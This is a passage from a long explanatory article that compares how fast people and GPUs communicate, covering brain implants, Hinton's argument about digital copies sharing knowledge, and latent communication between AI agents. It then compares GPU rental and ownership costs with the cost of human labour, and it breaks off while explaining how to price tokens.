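Hindustan Times' *A new device lets severely paralysed patients communicate more effectively* reports that Edward Chang's group decoded words and gestures at the same time from two paralysed people, with about two-thirds accuracy. The participants had about ten words or phrases and about ten gestures to choose from. A choice among ten options conveys 3.3 bits if decoding is perfect, but only about 1.3 bits at two-thirds accuracy with errors spread evenly, so a word and a gesture together would convey under 3 bits.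 The device restores the ability to combine speech and gesture, as most people do in every conversation, but it does not show that a person can express two independent streams of thought.

Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second in animal tests, which appears to contradict the prediction. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, call this the highest rate reported for any brain-computer interface, compared with estimates of about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the brain's surface and 1 for devices inside blood vessels. According to the preprint *SONIC*, a neural network used the recorded brain signals to identify which tones had been played, with a total delay of 56 milliseconds. When the researchers cut the delay to 11 milliseconds, the rate was still above 100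 bits per second.

That experiment measured how much information the implant could pick up about sounds the animal heard, and by every estimate the senses carry far more than 10 bits per second. The animal did not choose the tones or express anything. Paradromics cautions against expecting performance on this test to carry over directly to other uses. The result shows that the recording hardware can handle more than 200 bits per second, so it would probably not be the bottleneck in a person.

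A fast recorder is useful even if the user makes choices slowly. The brain signals for a single intended word are spread over many noisy neurons, and recording more of these neurons makes the decoded word more likely to be right. Angle compares the recorder to a speed camera, which needs a detailed picture to read the few characters on a number plate.

Jiang gives another reason why more electrodes may not speed up communication. A brain prepares words that the person then decides not to say, and it also responds to words the person is only reading. A device that sent all of these would transmit more bits, but the user would not have meant to say many of them. Someone would have to choose which words to keep, and that may be as slow as speaking. Jiang also notes that all existing measurements come from people using their bodies, so they cannot rule out that thought itself is faster.

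The results so far therefore don't contradict Zheng and Meister's prediction, but they hardly test it, because implants that are slower than speech cannot show whether thought could go faster than speech. Pharmaphorum's *Neuralink rival Paradromics cleared to start speech trial* reported that in late 2025 the US regulator cleared Paradromics to begin a trial of its implant in people who have lost the ability to speak. An implant that matched the speed of ordinary conversation would be a great success for the patients, but only a much faster one would count against the prediction.

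## How fast a GPU communicates

People express about 10 bits per second, whether they type, speak or use an implant. A GPU's rate depends on where the data is going. A Rubin GPU moves 19.2 TB/s from its HBM to its processor and 1.5 TB/s to other GPUs, while the text a model writes for one reader carries a few hundred bits per second. In function, the HBM traffic corresponds to traffic through the brain's synapses, the traffic between GPUs to speech between people, and the text to typing.

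### Memory traffic and synaptic traffic

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's internal traffic in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit that engineers devised for supercomputers. The TEPS benchmark builds a large random network of points joined by lines, called edges, and times how fast a machine can follow the edges outwards from a starting point. This tests how quickly the machine moves data around, rather than how quickly it does arithmetic. In the brain, the points are neurons and the edges are synapses, and each spike that arrives at a synapse traverses one edge:

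1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes/s = 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

Most of the uncertainty comes from the firing rate. If 10¹⁴ synapses each receive 0.1 to 10 spikes per second, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, a rounder range. The supercomputer Sequoia, the fastest machine in the benchmark's November 2014 ranking, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, near the bottom of both ranges.

The estimate leaves out communication within neurons and assumes that a spike carries about as much information as an edge traversal. It also counts every spike that arrives, although synapses fail to respond to many of them. A neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 connections by AI Impacts' count, while a point in the benchmark's network has 32. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little.

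A GPU has no great lead over the brain in internal traffic. The closest GPU equivalent to a spike passing through a synapse is reading a weight and multiplying a number by it. At 8 bits per weight, a Rubin reads 1.9 × 10¹³ weights per second, which is about the bottom of AI Impacts' range for the brain's synaptic events per second and 1/33 of the top. The brain has 5 to 190 times as many synaptic events per second as an H100 has weight reads.

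Even this comparison is rough. GPUs read weights mostly in sequence, which is easier than jumping between scattered addresses, as computers must in the TEPS benchmark. But batching raises the GPU's figure. With fifty conversations in a batch, a Rubin could use weights up to 9.6 × 10¹⁴ times per second, which is above the top of AI Impacts' range.

The figures for the GPU and the brain both count repeated data, so neither is an information rate. A GPU rereads the same weights for every token, and a neuron sends the same spike to thousands of synapses. If 86 billion neurons fire 0.1 to 2 times a second and each spike carries 2 bits, they produce at most 17 to 340 billion bits of distinct signals per second. That is a thousandth or less of the number of synaptic events per second.

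### Why memory limits writing speed

A synapse stores its strength and also applies it to incoming signals, so the brain doesn't have to carry strengths to a separate processor. A GPU has to bring the weights from HBM for each new token, which limits how fast it can write for one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights used per token

A dense model that occupies 70 GB can generate at most 48 tokens per second on an H100 (3,350 GB/s divided by 70 GB) and about 267 on a Rubin that delivers 97 per cent of its rated bandwidth.

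Most of the processor's arithmetic capacity sits idle in the meantime. An H100 can do about 600 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM, but one conversation needs only two operations per 8-bit weight, a multiplication and an addition. About 300 conversations could therefore share each read of the weights before arithmetic became the limit. The KV caches often fill the memory before that number is reached, since a 70 GB model leaves only 10 GB free on an H100.

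A brain cannot batch in this way. It takes input from one body's senses and has one working memory, and its synapses have no idle time in which to process a second person's thoughts. Adding users raises a GPU's total output, but a person who takes on a second conversation has to divide their attention.

Real systems fall well short of the bandwidth limit when they serve one user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), which report on a public benchmark of AI hardware, describe a server with eight B200s and a combined memory bandwidth of 64 TB/s. To run the open-weight model GLM-5 at 4 bits, the server has to read about 21 GB of weights for each token, so it could in theory write 3,047 tokens per second for one user, but the best result with conventional software was 256.

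The reason is latency. Conventional software runs thousands of small programs on the GPU one after another, and starting and finishing them takes longer than reading the weights. The delay before memory responds has also not improved, although bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation. TileRT replaces the small programs with a single one that runs continuously. Using 8-bit weights on eight B200s, it reached 494 tokens per second, about a third of the bandwidth limit of about 1,520, but all eight GPUs serve one user at a time.

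### From one GPU to another

A Rubin can send 1.5 TB/s to other GPUs in its rack, so it could copy all 288 GB of its HBM in 0.19 seconds. Speaking Landauer's billion bits aloud nonstop would take a person 297 days at 39 bits per second, or 2.4 years at the lower estimate of 13 bits per second. In raw bits per second, the GPU is about 300 billion times as fast as a person speaking at 39 bits per second.

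The copy takes longer over greater distances. Sending it to another rack takes about a second, and sending it over a 10-gigabit internet connection takes nearly four minutes, which is still far less time than talking would take.

The 297 days cover only the speaking. By Landauer's estimate, people retain about 2 bits per second, so a listener would need nearly 16 years without sleep to absorb a billion bits, even if the speaker could put them all into words. A GPU can use the copy as soon as it arrives. But if its memory is full, it has to erase 288 GB to make room, whereas people who listen to someone else's life story keep their own memories.

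When a model is too big for one GPU, several GPUs each hold part of it and exchange intermediate results for every token. The human counterpart of this traffic is communication within one brain. About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of the brain, and if each fires once a second at 2 bits per spike, they carry 400 million bits per second. A Rubin GPU's links can send 30,000 times as much. That ratio is ten million times smaller than the ratio between the links and human speech.

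### From a model to its reader

The typist's measure works for a language model as well. At 100 tokens per second, four characters per token and 1 bit per character, a model conveys

100 × 4 × 1 = 400 bits/s

or 40 times as much as an advanced typist. That is about 80 words a second, while an average adult reads about four. The reader therefore sets the pace, and takes in about 20 bits per second however fast the model writes. Faster writing still helps when the model is working through a problem in text that nobody will read, or when another program uses the output.

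The figure of 400 bits applies to a reader who can predict English about as well as a language model can. The text could convey no information to an identical copy of the model with the same prompt. If the software always picks the most likely token and its calculations are repeatable, the copy can compute every word in advance.

One GPU usually generates text for many users at once. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how many tokens a system generates per second. The table shows NVIDIA's results for the open-weight model DeepSeek R1, divided by the number of GPUs. The columns differ in how fast each user must receive text.

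| GPU | No minimum speed | At least 12.5 tokens/s per user | At least 67 tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin (preview result) | 16,400 | 16,300 | 9,100 |
| B300, in a GB300 rack | 9,400 | 7,000 | 3,600 |
| B200, in a GB200 rack | 7,300 | 5,600 | 3,300 |

A Rubin writing 16,300 tokens per second could serve up to 1,300 people at once, each at about twice their reading speed. Its total output is 65,000 bits per second, as much as 6,500 typists produce. If every user must get at least 67 tokens per second, the number of users falls to about 136 and the total output nearly halves. Output also depends on the model. A B300 writes 16,600 tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b and no minimum speed, compared with 9,400 with DeepSeek R1.

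SemiAnalysis found a steeper trade-off in one configuration for GLM-5. Raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the total from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. These totals include the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, so they are higher than its writing speed. By this count, the TileRT server handles about 1,280 tokens per second in total when its only user receives 340.

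Counting input makes an even bigger difference in tests with AI agents that write software. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72* (2026) reports up to 65,387 tokens per second per GPU, at 100 tokens per second for each user. Requests in that test have a median length of 140,000 tokens, and nearly all of that text can come from a cache of previously processed input. Most of the 65,387 tokens are therefore probably cached input that the GPU neither wrote nor reprocessed.

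A GPU moves far more data internally than it outputs. Each second, a Rubin can read 150 trillion bits from HBM to write 65,000 bits of text, which is more than two billion bits read for each bit written. The brain has roughly 2 to 60 trillion synaptic events for each bit that a person expresses.

### Hinton's argument about sharing knowledge

Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher and Nobel laureate, argues that digital systems have a decisive advantage over people because they can share what they learn much faster. The argument appears in Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, and, with numbers, in a talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). It has five steps:

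1. A digital model is separate from its hardware, so the same model can run on many machines. Hinton calls it immortal because it survives the loss of any one of them.
2. A brain is analogue, and its knowledge depends on the peculiarities of its own cells. The knowledge dies with the brain, and no other brain could use a copy of its connection strengths.
3. People can pass on knowledge only through what they say and do, which others learn to imitate. A sentence carries about 100 bits.
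4. Identical copies of a digital model can study different data and then average the changes that each wants to make to its weights. A model with a trillion weights shares trillions of bits this way.
5. Digital systems can therefore learn far more than any person, and may be a better form of intelligence.

Hinton adds that digital computers can use backpropagation, a method for working out how each weight should change, and that it scales better than any learning method yet found for analogue hardware. This advantage doesn't depend on how fast the copies communicate.

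Suppose two identical copies of a model have read different pages. One calculates that a certain weight should rise by 0.02, and the other that it should fall by 0.01. Both raise it by the average, 0.005, and do the same for every other weight. The copies remain identical, and each has also learned from the pages the other read. Companies routinely train large models this way, with thousands of GPUs working on different parts of the text.

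Hinton's figure for speech is about right. At 5 bits a word, a 20-word sentence carries 100 bits and takes seven or eight seconds to say. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes a later version in which copies of a digital model exchange "of the order of a trillion bits of information". A trillion bits is the amount of data that crosses the links, and that data contains much less information.

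### Raw bits and learned bits

The difference is large for the example that Morris and colleagues mention, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. If copies of the model average their changes after every 15 million tokens, they make a million exchanges. At 16 bits per weight, each copy sends 128 billion bits per exchange. The finished model can retain at most 3.6 GB, or 29 billion bits, so each exchange adds at most about 29,000 bits on average, equal to 290 of Hinton's sentences. Each copy therefore sends more than four million bits for every bit the model keeps.

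GPUs still have a large advantage over people. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 7.2 × 10²³ for this model. One H100 running at 400 trillion operations per second would need 57 years. A thousand of them, exchanging data every 1.8 seconds, could finish in three weeks if they lost no time to communication. The model would then gain up to 16,000 bits per second, compared with 2 for a person.

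Hinton's 2023 text says that chatbots "can learn thousands of times more than any one person". This is true of the amount of text they are trained on. Someone who read three words a second every waking moment for 70 years would read 4.4 billion words, and the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 2,000 times as much. However, that model can retain only 29 times as much as Landauer's estimate for a person. A model with a trillion parameters could retain up to 3,600 times as much as a person, so the claim may also hold for retention in the largest models if they come close to their maximum capacity.

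The figure of 100 bits per sentence doesn't account for how many people a written sentence can reach. Someone can write down a discovery once, and millions can read it without taking any more of the author's time. But each reader still takes it in at about 20 bits per second.

### When copies can share

Averaging works only if each weight does the same job in every copy. OpenAI could not average one of its models with one of Google's, because they have different structures. Even two models with the same structure usually can't be combined by plain averaging if they started from different random weights, because their knowledge is arranged differently, as it is in two brains.

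Different networks can still learn from each other by distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. Hinton's *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021) says that this is less effective than sharing weights but works quite well, and compares it to scientists learning from one another. The networks don't need inputs with the same structure. Distillation is much like human teaching, except that the teacher network can answer millions of questions and give the probability of every possible answer.

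A brain cannot copy its knowledge to another brain, but the same paper suggests that distillation might share knowledge between parts of one brain. The visual system has about 10¹³ synapses, but a child makes only about 10⁹ glances in the first ten years, which leaves about 10,000 synapses to adjust for each glance. If neighbouring parts of the visual system also taught each other, each glance would provide more to learn from.

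In interviews, Hinton has made a stronger version of his claim, comparing digital copies to 10,000 people who automatically know whatever any one of them learns. The Korean OhmyNews article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") objects that chatbots learn mainly while a company prepares a new version, not from users during conversations.

The objection to the word "instantly" is sound, because a chatbot told about a new bug in someone's program does not pass the information to its copies in other conversations. If the company adds the conversation to its training data, every copy of the next version might have the information, but only after its release.

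The article's other objections are weaker. One is the question of how copies could combine their learning when one copy's update would raise a weight and another's would lower it. Developers resolve such conflicts by averaging the updates, as they do in every large training run. Another is that different hardware can round numbers differently, so copies don't always produce exactly the same result. These small differences don't prevent sharing, because all the copies can receive the same updated weights.

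### Models that exchange internal states

*Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) points out that AI agents working together usually communicate in text. One agent might write a plan, a second criticise it and a third carry it out. An agent writing 100 tokens per second sends 400 bits per second, about 30 times as much as a person speaking. Hinton's figure of trillions of bits does not apply to these conversations, even if all the agents are copies of one model.

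Researchers are trying to let models communicate without text. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen such projects and compares the information in a token with the size of the hidden state the model uses to choose it. A token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. The hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers that also reflects the alternative tokens and how likely each one was. Liu puts its raw size at more than 40,000 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each would take about 131,000 bits.

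Those figures are again in raw bits. A hidden state, like the KV cache, can be recomputed from the text and the weights, so sending it to an identical copy helps only when the sender has read something the receiver has not, or when it saves time.

The projects differ in what they send. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2024 method that sends a weighted average of the lists of numbers that represent tokens, instead of a single token. Later methods send hidden states or whole KV caches, and the paper's own method sends only one layer's cache to reduce the amount of data. Copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, while different models generally need a learned translation between them (*See What I See, Know What I Think*, 2026).

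*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trained such translators. Pairs of different models that exchanged caches were on average 3.1 to 5.4 per cent more accurate than pairs that exchanged text, and 2.5 times as fast. Rossi and colleagues report that the translator took up 956 MB and that both models had to be working from the same text. They built a 13 MB translator that was more accurate in some early tests. When the models have different texts, their method sends a summary of what the receiver lacks, which was 8.5 times as fast as writing.

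These gains are far smaller than the speed of the links would suggest. Writing 1,000 tokens at 100 per second takes ten seconds, while a Rubin could send a 1,000-token cache from gpt-oss-120b, which is 37 MB, in 25 microseconds. But a faster link speeds up only the transfer, and the sender still has to process its text and the receiver still has to write its answer one token at a time.

It is also unclear how much the models learn from each other's caches. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by swapping the caches. The researchers gave the sender four made-up facts, each linking two nonsense words, and asked the receiver a multiple-choice question about one of them. With the right cache, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from facts that could not answer the question,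 it got 23 to 25 per cent right, no better than guessing among four options. When the receiver got the cache from another question's facts, nearly two-thirds of the answers followed those wrong facts, so it was clearly using the cache.

On standard tests of mathematics, science and medicine, which the receiving model could attempt alone, a cache from the wrong question worked about as well as the right one. On the medical test, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 percentage points, but using another question's cache changed the score by only 0.4 points. Receiving a normal cache helped the model, apparently regardless of which question it came from.

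How much information got through also depended on the method. When the receiver needed facts from the sender, a system that passed the whole cache between copies of one model delivered them almost perfectly, while one that passed only some layers delivered part of them. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of specific facts through the released version of Cache-to-Cache. This is compatible with its higher test scores, but casts doubt on the idea that shared thoughts produced them.

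Even the perfect result involved at most about 260 bits, the most that eight nonsense words of seven letters can contain, which is less than a model writes in a second. Qwen3-8B again answered every question correctly when the researchers put the facts into the receiver's prompt as ordinary text. Another model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, scored 84 to 86 per cent with the cache and almost 100 per cent with the text. Text also leaves a record that people can read, so Liu recommends it wherever someone has to check what the agents told each other.

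## What an hour costs

In late November 2026, an H100 rented for about $3 an hour, while an average private-sector employee costs a US company about $46 an hour. Cloud companies have quoted anywhere from $0.79 to more than $12 an hour for the same GPU, and labour costs vary just as widely around the world.

### Rent, owner's cost and electricity

Most companies that use GPUs rent them, either from hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) or from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in AI hardware. With on-demand rental, the customer can start at once and stop at any time. Spot rental is cheaper because the cloud company can take the GPU back at short notice, and the rental price changes with demand. A contract fixes the price for months or years, and the customer usually pays part of the total in advance.

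Contracts of six months or more make up most of the GPU rental market, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Providers and customers negotiate these contracts privately, so public price lists cover only a minority of rented hours.

The owner's full cost per hour is the hardware's purchase price spread over its service life, plus power, building, network and staff. Electricity is a small part of that, but people sometimes quote it as the cost of running AI.

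### Rents in late 2026

The table gives dollars per GPU-hour from three price lists and one market reading. CoreWeave, a neocloud, listed its prices in early December. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* shows on-demand rates in effect since 1 October. The August edition of AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* covers short, prepaid reservations on Amazon's cloud. The market reading, for 28 November, comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which calls its figures "implied" rents and does not name the index behind them.

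| GPU | CoreWeave, on demand | CoreWeave, spot | Nebius, on demand | AWS, prepaid | EconoTimes, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $8.07 | $2.78 | $4.50 | $4.72–5.19 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $8.14 | $2.96 | $5.40 | $5.97–6.87 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $14.38 | $5.01 | $8.50 | $12.36 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $18.80 | $5.40 | $9.50 | $14.04 | $10.85 |

The AWS column is out of date for the H100. The price had risen to $5.97 by October, according to a later update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

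Rubin is missing because nobody has published a price for it. Spheron (2026), which sells GPU time, reported in October that no cloud company had listed an hourly rate for it, and CoreWeave's December price list still didn't include one.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, 141 GB instead of 80. CoreWeave charges 1 per cent more for the H200, but its implied rent is more than double the H100's. The implied H200 rent had risen 14.7 per cent in a single week, so it may reflect a temporary shortage more than a lasting difference in value.

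### Why quotes for one chip differ eightfold

The consultancy IntuitionLabs found H100s renting for $1.49 an hour on small marketplaces and up to $12.29 on demand from hyperscalers, more than eight times the price for nearly identical chips.

Much of the range comes from whether the provider can interrupt the rental and how long the customer commits to it. Nebius's interruptible H100s start at $0.79 an hour, less than a fifth of its on-demand price. In March, Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price* (2026) listed a B200 at $14.24 an hour on demand, $11.22 with a one-year commitment and $10.46 with a three-year commitment. Customers who also gave up the right to switch to another family of machines paid $6.15.

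The price also depends on the seller. CoreWeave charges 79 per cent more than Nebius for an on-demand H100, though both supply the same number of virtual CPUs with each GPU and similar amounts of ordinary memory. Location makes less difference to the price. AWS charged about 10 per cent more for H100s in the US than in Tokyo or London.

Some quoted prices are also for GPUs that nobody can get. SemiAnalysis explains that sellers keep on-demand prices fixed for long periods, so when demand rises, the GPUs sell out before the price changes. By March 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. Capacity for large commitments is scarce too. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that AWS has already allocated part of its 2028 capacity.

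### The rise in rents

H100 rents had been falling for two years, and until late 2025 most people in the industry expected them to keep falling as newer and more efficient chips arrived. The middle half of one-year contract prices fell from $2.70–3.40 in early 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

The typical hourly price on a one-year contract then rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, even though the chip was four years old. SemiAnalysis says the price rose because AI agents and image and video generators were using far more computing, and because AI companies were renewing their old H100 contracts instead of releasing the chips. It also cites higher memory prices, which made new servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or cancel new clusters. SemiAnalysis has an interest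 in this market because it helps to arrange GPU rentals and sells price data, but other evidence is consistent with its account.

Rents kept rising into the autumn. The H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures reported in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Nebius raised its on-demand H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, its second increase in three months, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised prices by 25 per cent in July and another 10 per cent later in the quarter. A year earlier, CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* had listed the H100 at $6.16 and the B200 at $8.60. The B200 price has since risen by two-thirds.

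According to Observer, NVIDIA told investors in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips were paying up to twice their original rate, even though token prices had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May.

The size of the increase depends on the index. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from Ornn, another price tracker, that put the rise since January at 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200. SemiAnalysis's composite index for the H100, which mixes posted prices with contract surveys, stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October to March, while the price of one-year contracts rose by 38 per cent. By mid-year, one-year contracts had become rare. SemiAnalysis (2026) knew of only a few neoclouds still offering them, and some wanted full payment in advance.

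### What the hour costs an owner

Rent during a shortage is a poor guide to what the hardware costs to provide. The B300 is a good chip for estimating that cost because it has both a market rent and a reported purchase price. Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for computing power, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $3.99 million for a rack of 72, or $55,400 per GPU, including its share of the rack's CPUs and internal network.

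According to SemiAnalysis, a 50-megawatt cluster runs about 24,000 of these GPUs, or 2.1 kilowatts per GPU. The other inputs below are assumed round numbers, which readers can replace.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rack hardware | $55,400 over five years (43,800 hours) | $1.27 |
| Other network and storage | 15 per cent of the hardware price | $0.19 |
| Interest | 10 per cent a year on half the price, on average | $0.36 |
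| Electricity | 2.1 kW at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.21 |
| Building and cooling equipment | $150 per kilowatt per month | $0.43 |
| Staff and repairs | 4 per cent of the hardware price per year | $0.25 |
| Total | | $2.71 |

The owner pays nearly all of this whether or not anyone is using the GPU. If customers use it 85 per cent of the time, each used hour costs $2.71 / 0.85, or $3.19. At 50 per cent, each used hour costs $5.42, so idle time adds much more to the cost than electricity does.

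The purchase price is uncertain too. A source told Tom's Hardware that these racks cost $6 million to $6.5 million, which would raise the cost per used hour at 85 per cent use to about $4.60. For Rubin, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million per rack. The same method gives about $5.90 per used hour, which is the closest available figure because no cloud company has published a Rubin price yet.

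A B300 costs its owner $3 to $5 an hour and rents for $10.85. At that rent, 7 to 11 months of continuous use would pay for the hardware. Even so, CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter, and its interest payments were 23 per cent of its revenue, according to figures in Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

Old contracts explain much of the difference. CoreWeave (2026) says that new contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt. At 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, that is $9.50 an hour, close to the market rent. But the short seller Jim Chanos, quoted by International Business Times, puts revenue across CoreWeave's whole fleet at $9.2 million per megawatt, or about $2.20 an hour by the same conversion. That conversion is rough because the fleet includes older chips that use less power, but the average customer is clearly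 paying far less than a new one.

Prices in China show a different balance between buying and renting. In September, Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reported an offer of an eight-GPU H100 server for 3.4 million yuan, or 40 months of the highest rent for such a server in the Yangtze River Delta. This is a single quote, which the publication cautions against relying on. In October, a five-year contract there cost 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. That is about $2, within the range of American contract prices in the spring.

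### An hour of a person

An hour's work in the US private sector cost employers an average of about $46 in mid-2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Wages made up about $32 of that, and the other $14 went on benefits such as health insurance, paid leave and the employer's payroll taxes. Ordinary pay growth since then would add a dollar or two.

The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and payroll taxes bring the employer's cost to about $7.80, though many states set a higher minimum. The International Labour Organization estimated a world average wage of $1,480 a month from 2009 data for 72 countries, or about $8.50 an hour for a 40-hour week. The estimate is old and excludes the self-employed, including hundreds of millions of small farmers. It also adjusts for local prices, so employers in poorer countries paid fewer dollars than it implies.

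| One hour of | Price | Against $46 (US average) | Against $7.80 (US minimum) | Against $8.50 (world average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, implied rent | $2.95 | 16 times less | 2.6 times less | 2.9 times less |
| B300, owner's cost | $3.19 | 14 times less | 2.4 times less | 2.7 times less |
| B300, implied rent | $10.85 | 4.2 times less | 1.4 times more | 1.3 times more |
| B300, CoreWeave on demand | $18.80 | 2.4 times less | 2.4 times more | 2.2 times more |

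A GPU-hour costs less than an hour of an average American's work at every price in the table, but renting a new GPU at the market rate costs more per hour than a worker on the federal minimum wage.

The cost gap is narrower over a whole year, because a GPU rented around the clock is billed for 8,760 hours while a full-time employee works about 1,800. At the implied rents, an H100 costs about $26,000 a year and a B300 about $95,000, against roughly $83,000 for the average employee. A company that needs a GPU only during office hours can avoid most of that cost by renting on demand, if it can find one.

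The two hourly figures also cover different things. A GPU's rent includes its building, its power and any profit the seller makes, while the $46 leaves out the employee's desk, computer and office.

### Twenty watts against seven hundred

The brain runs on about 20 watts and an H100 on up to 700, or 35 times as much. The H100 also needs a server, and NVIDIA rates its eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. Adding a fifth for cooling and other losses gives about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 75 times the brain's power. A Rubin GPU's share of its rack's power is 3.2 kilowatts, or 160 times the brain's.

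At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 costs 7 cents an hour for the chip alone and 15 cents including its share of the data centre's other electricity use. The brain uses 20 watts, which would cost a fifth of a cent an hour as electricity, but food is a much more expensive source of energy. The brain needs 17 kilocalories an hour, so if someone spends $10 a day on 2,400 kilocalories, feeding their brain costs 7 cents an hour, the same as powering the H100 chip.

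A brain needs a body, as a GPU needs a server, so the comparison counts the whole person. A person uses about 116 watts, a thirteenth of the power used by an H100 and its share of the data centre, but the person's food costs 42 cents an hour, nearly three times as much as that electricity. Neither affects the price of an hour much. Electricity is 8 per cent of the owner's cost in the B300 estimate, and food is less than 1 per cent of the $46 that a person's hour costs.

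### An early attempt to price a brain's worth of hardware

The comparisons so far are between the cost of one GPU and the cost of one person, regardless of what each can do. In 2015, AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* estimated the hourly cost of running enough hardware to match a brain. It took estimates of the brain's computing speed, internal communication and storage, multiplied each by the price of hardware at the time, and spread the cost over five years.

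| Resource | Estimate for the brain | Hardware price in 2015 | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s | $3 per billion FLOP/s | $2 to $700 billion |
| Communication | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS | $11,000 per billion TEPS | $4,700 to $170,000 |
| Storage | 10 to 100 TB | $30 per TB | $0.007 to $0.07 |

FLOP/s means floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) per second. TEPS is the measure used earlier for the brain's internal traffic. The communication row includes energy.

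Almost all the uncertainty within each row comes from the brain, since hardware has a market price. The computation range spans more than eleven orders of magnitude because researchers disagree about what a computer would have to reproduce. Low estimates include little more than the signals between neurons, while high ones also include the chemistry inside each cell. The communication range is only 36-fold and comes mostly from uncertainty about how often neurons fire.

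Cheaper hardware lowers both ends of the computation range by the same factor. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so at $2.95 an hour the range becomes 9 cents to $30 billion, a 24-fold fall in eleven years. AI Impacts had found that prices were falling about tenfold every four years. At that rate, computing would now be more than 500 times cheaper. Part of the shortfall is because the new figure is a rental price, which also covers power, the building and any profit, while the 2015 figure covers only buying the hardware.

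AI Impacts points out that the three rows cannot simply be added together, because a machine bought for its communication also comes with computing power. The list also leaves out other hardware that a working system might need.

AI Impacts priced storage as disk space, which makes it look almost free. At $30 per terabyte, the 62.5 TB that 10¹⁴ synapses could record would cost 4 cents an hour. CoreWeave now charges 6 cents per gigabyte per month for the most expensive tier of its object storage, a kind of online storage for large amounts of data. That comes to about $5 an hour for 62.5 TB. Holding it all in HBM would take 217 B300s and cost about $2,350 an hour, 55,000 times as much as the disks.

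## From an hour of hardware to an hour of work

A B300 rents for $10.85 an hour and an average American employee costs $46 an hour, but they don't do comparable amounts of work in that hour. A large model needs several GPUs, each GPU serves many users at once, and some of the output is wrong. A fair comparison has to use the cost of a finished, correct piece of work.

The hourly cost of AI per user depends on how many people share the GPUs. Kimi K3 needs at least six B300s, which together rent for $65 an hour, so anyone who hired them for a single conversation would pay more than an employee costs. But a GPU can serve many users at once. In NVIDIA's results for DeepSeek R1, one B300 generated 3,600 tokens per second while giving every user at least 67. That is enough for about 54 users, at 20 cents an hour each.

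### From rent to the price of a task

To turn rent into a price for text, divide it by the number of tokens the GPU writes in an hour:

cost per million tokens = rent per hour × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

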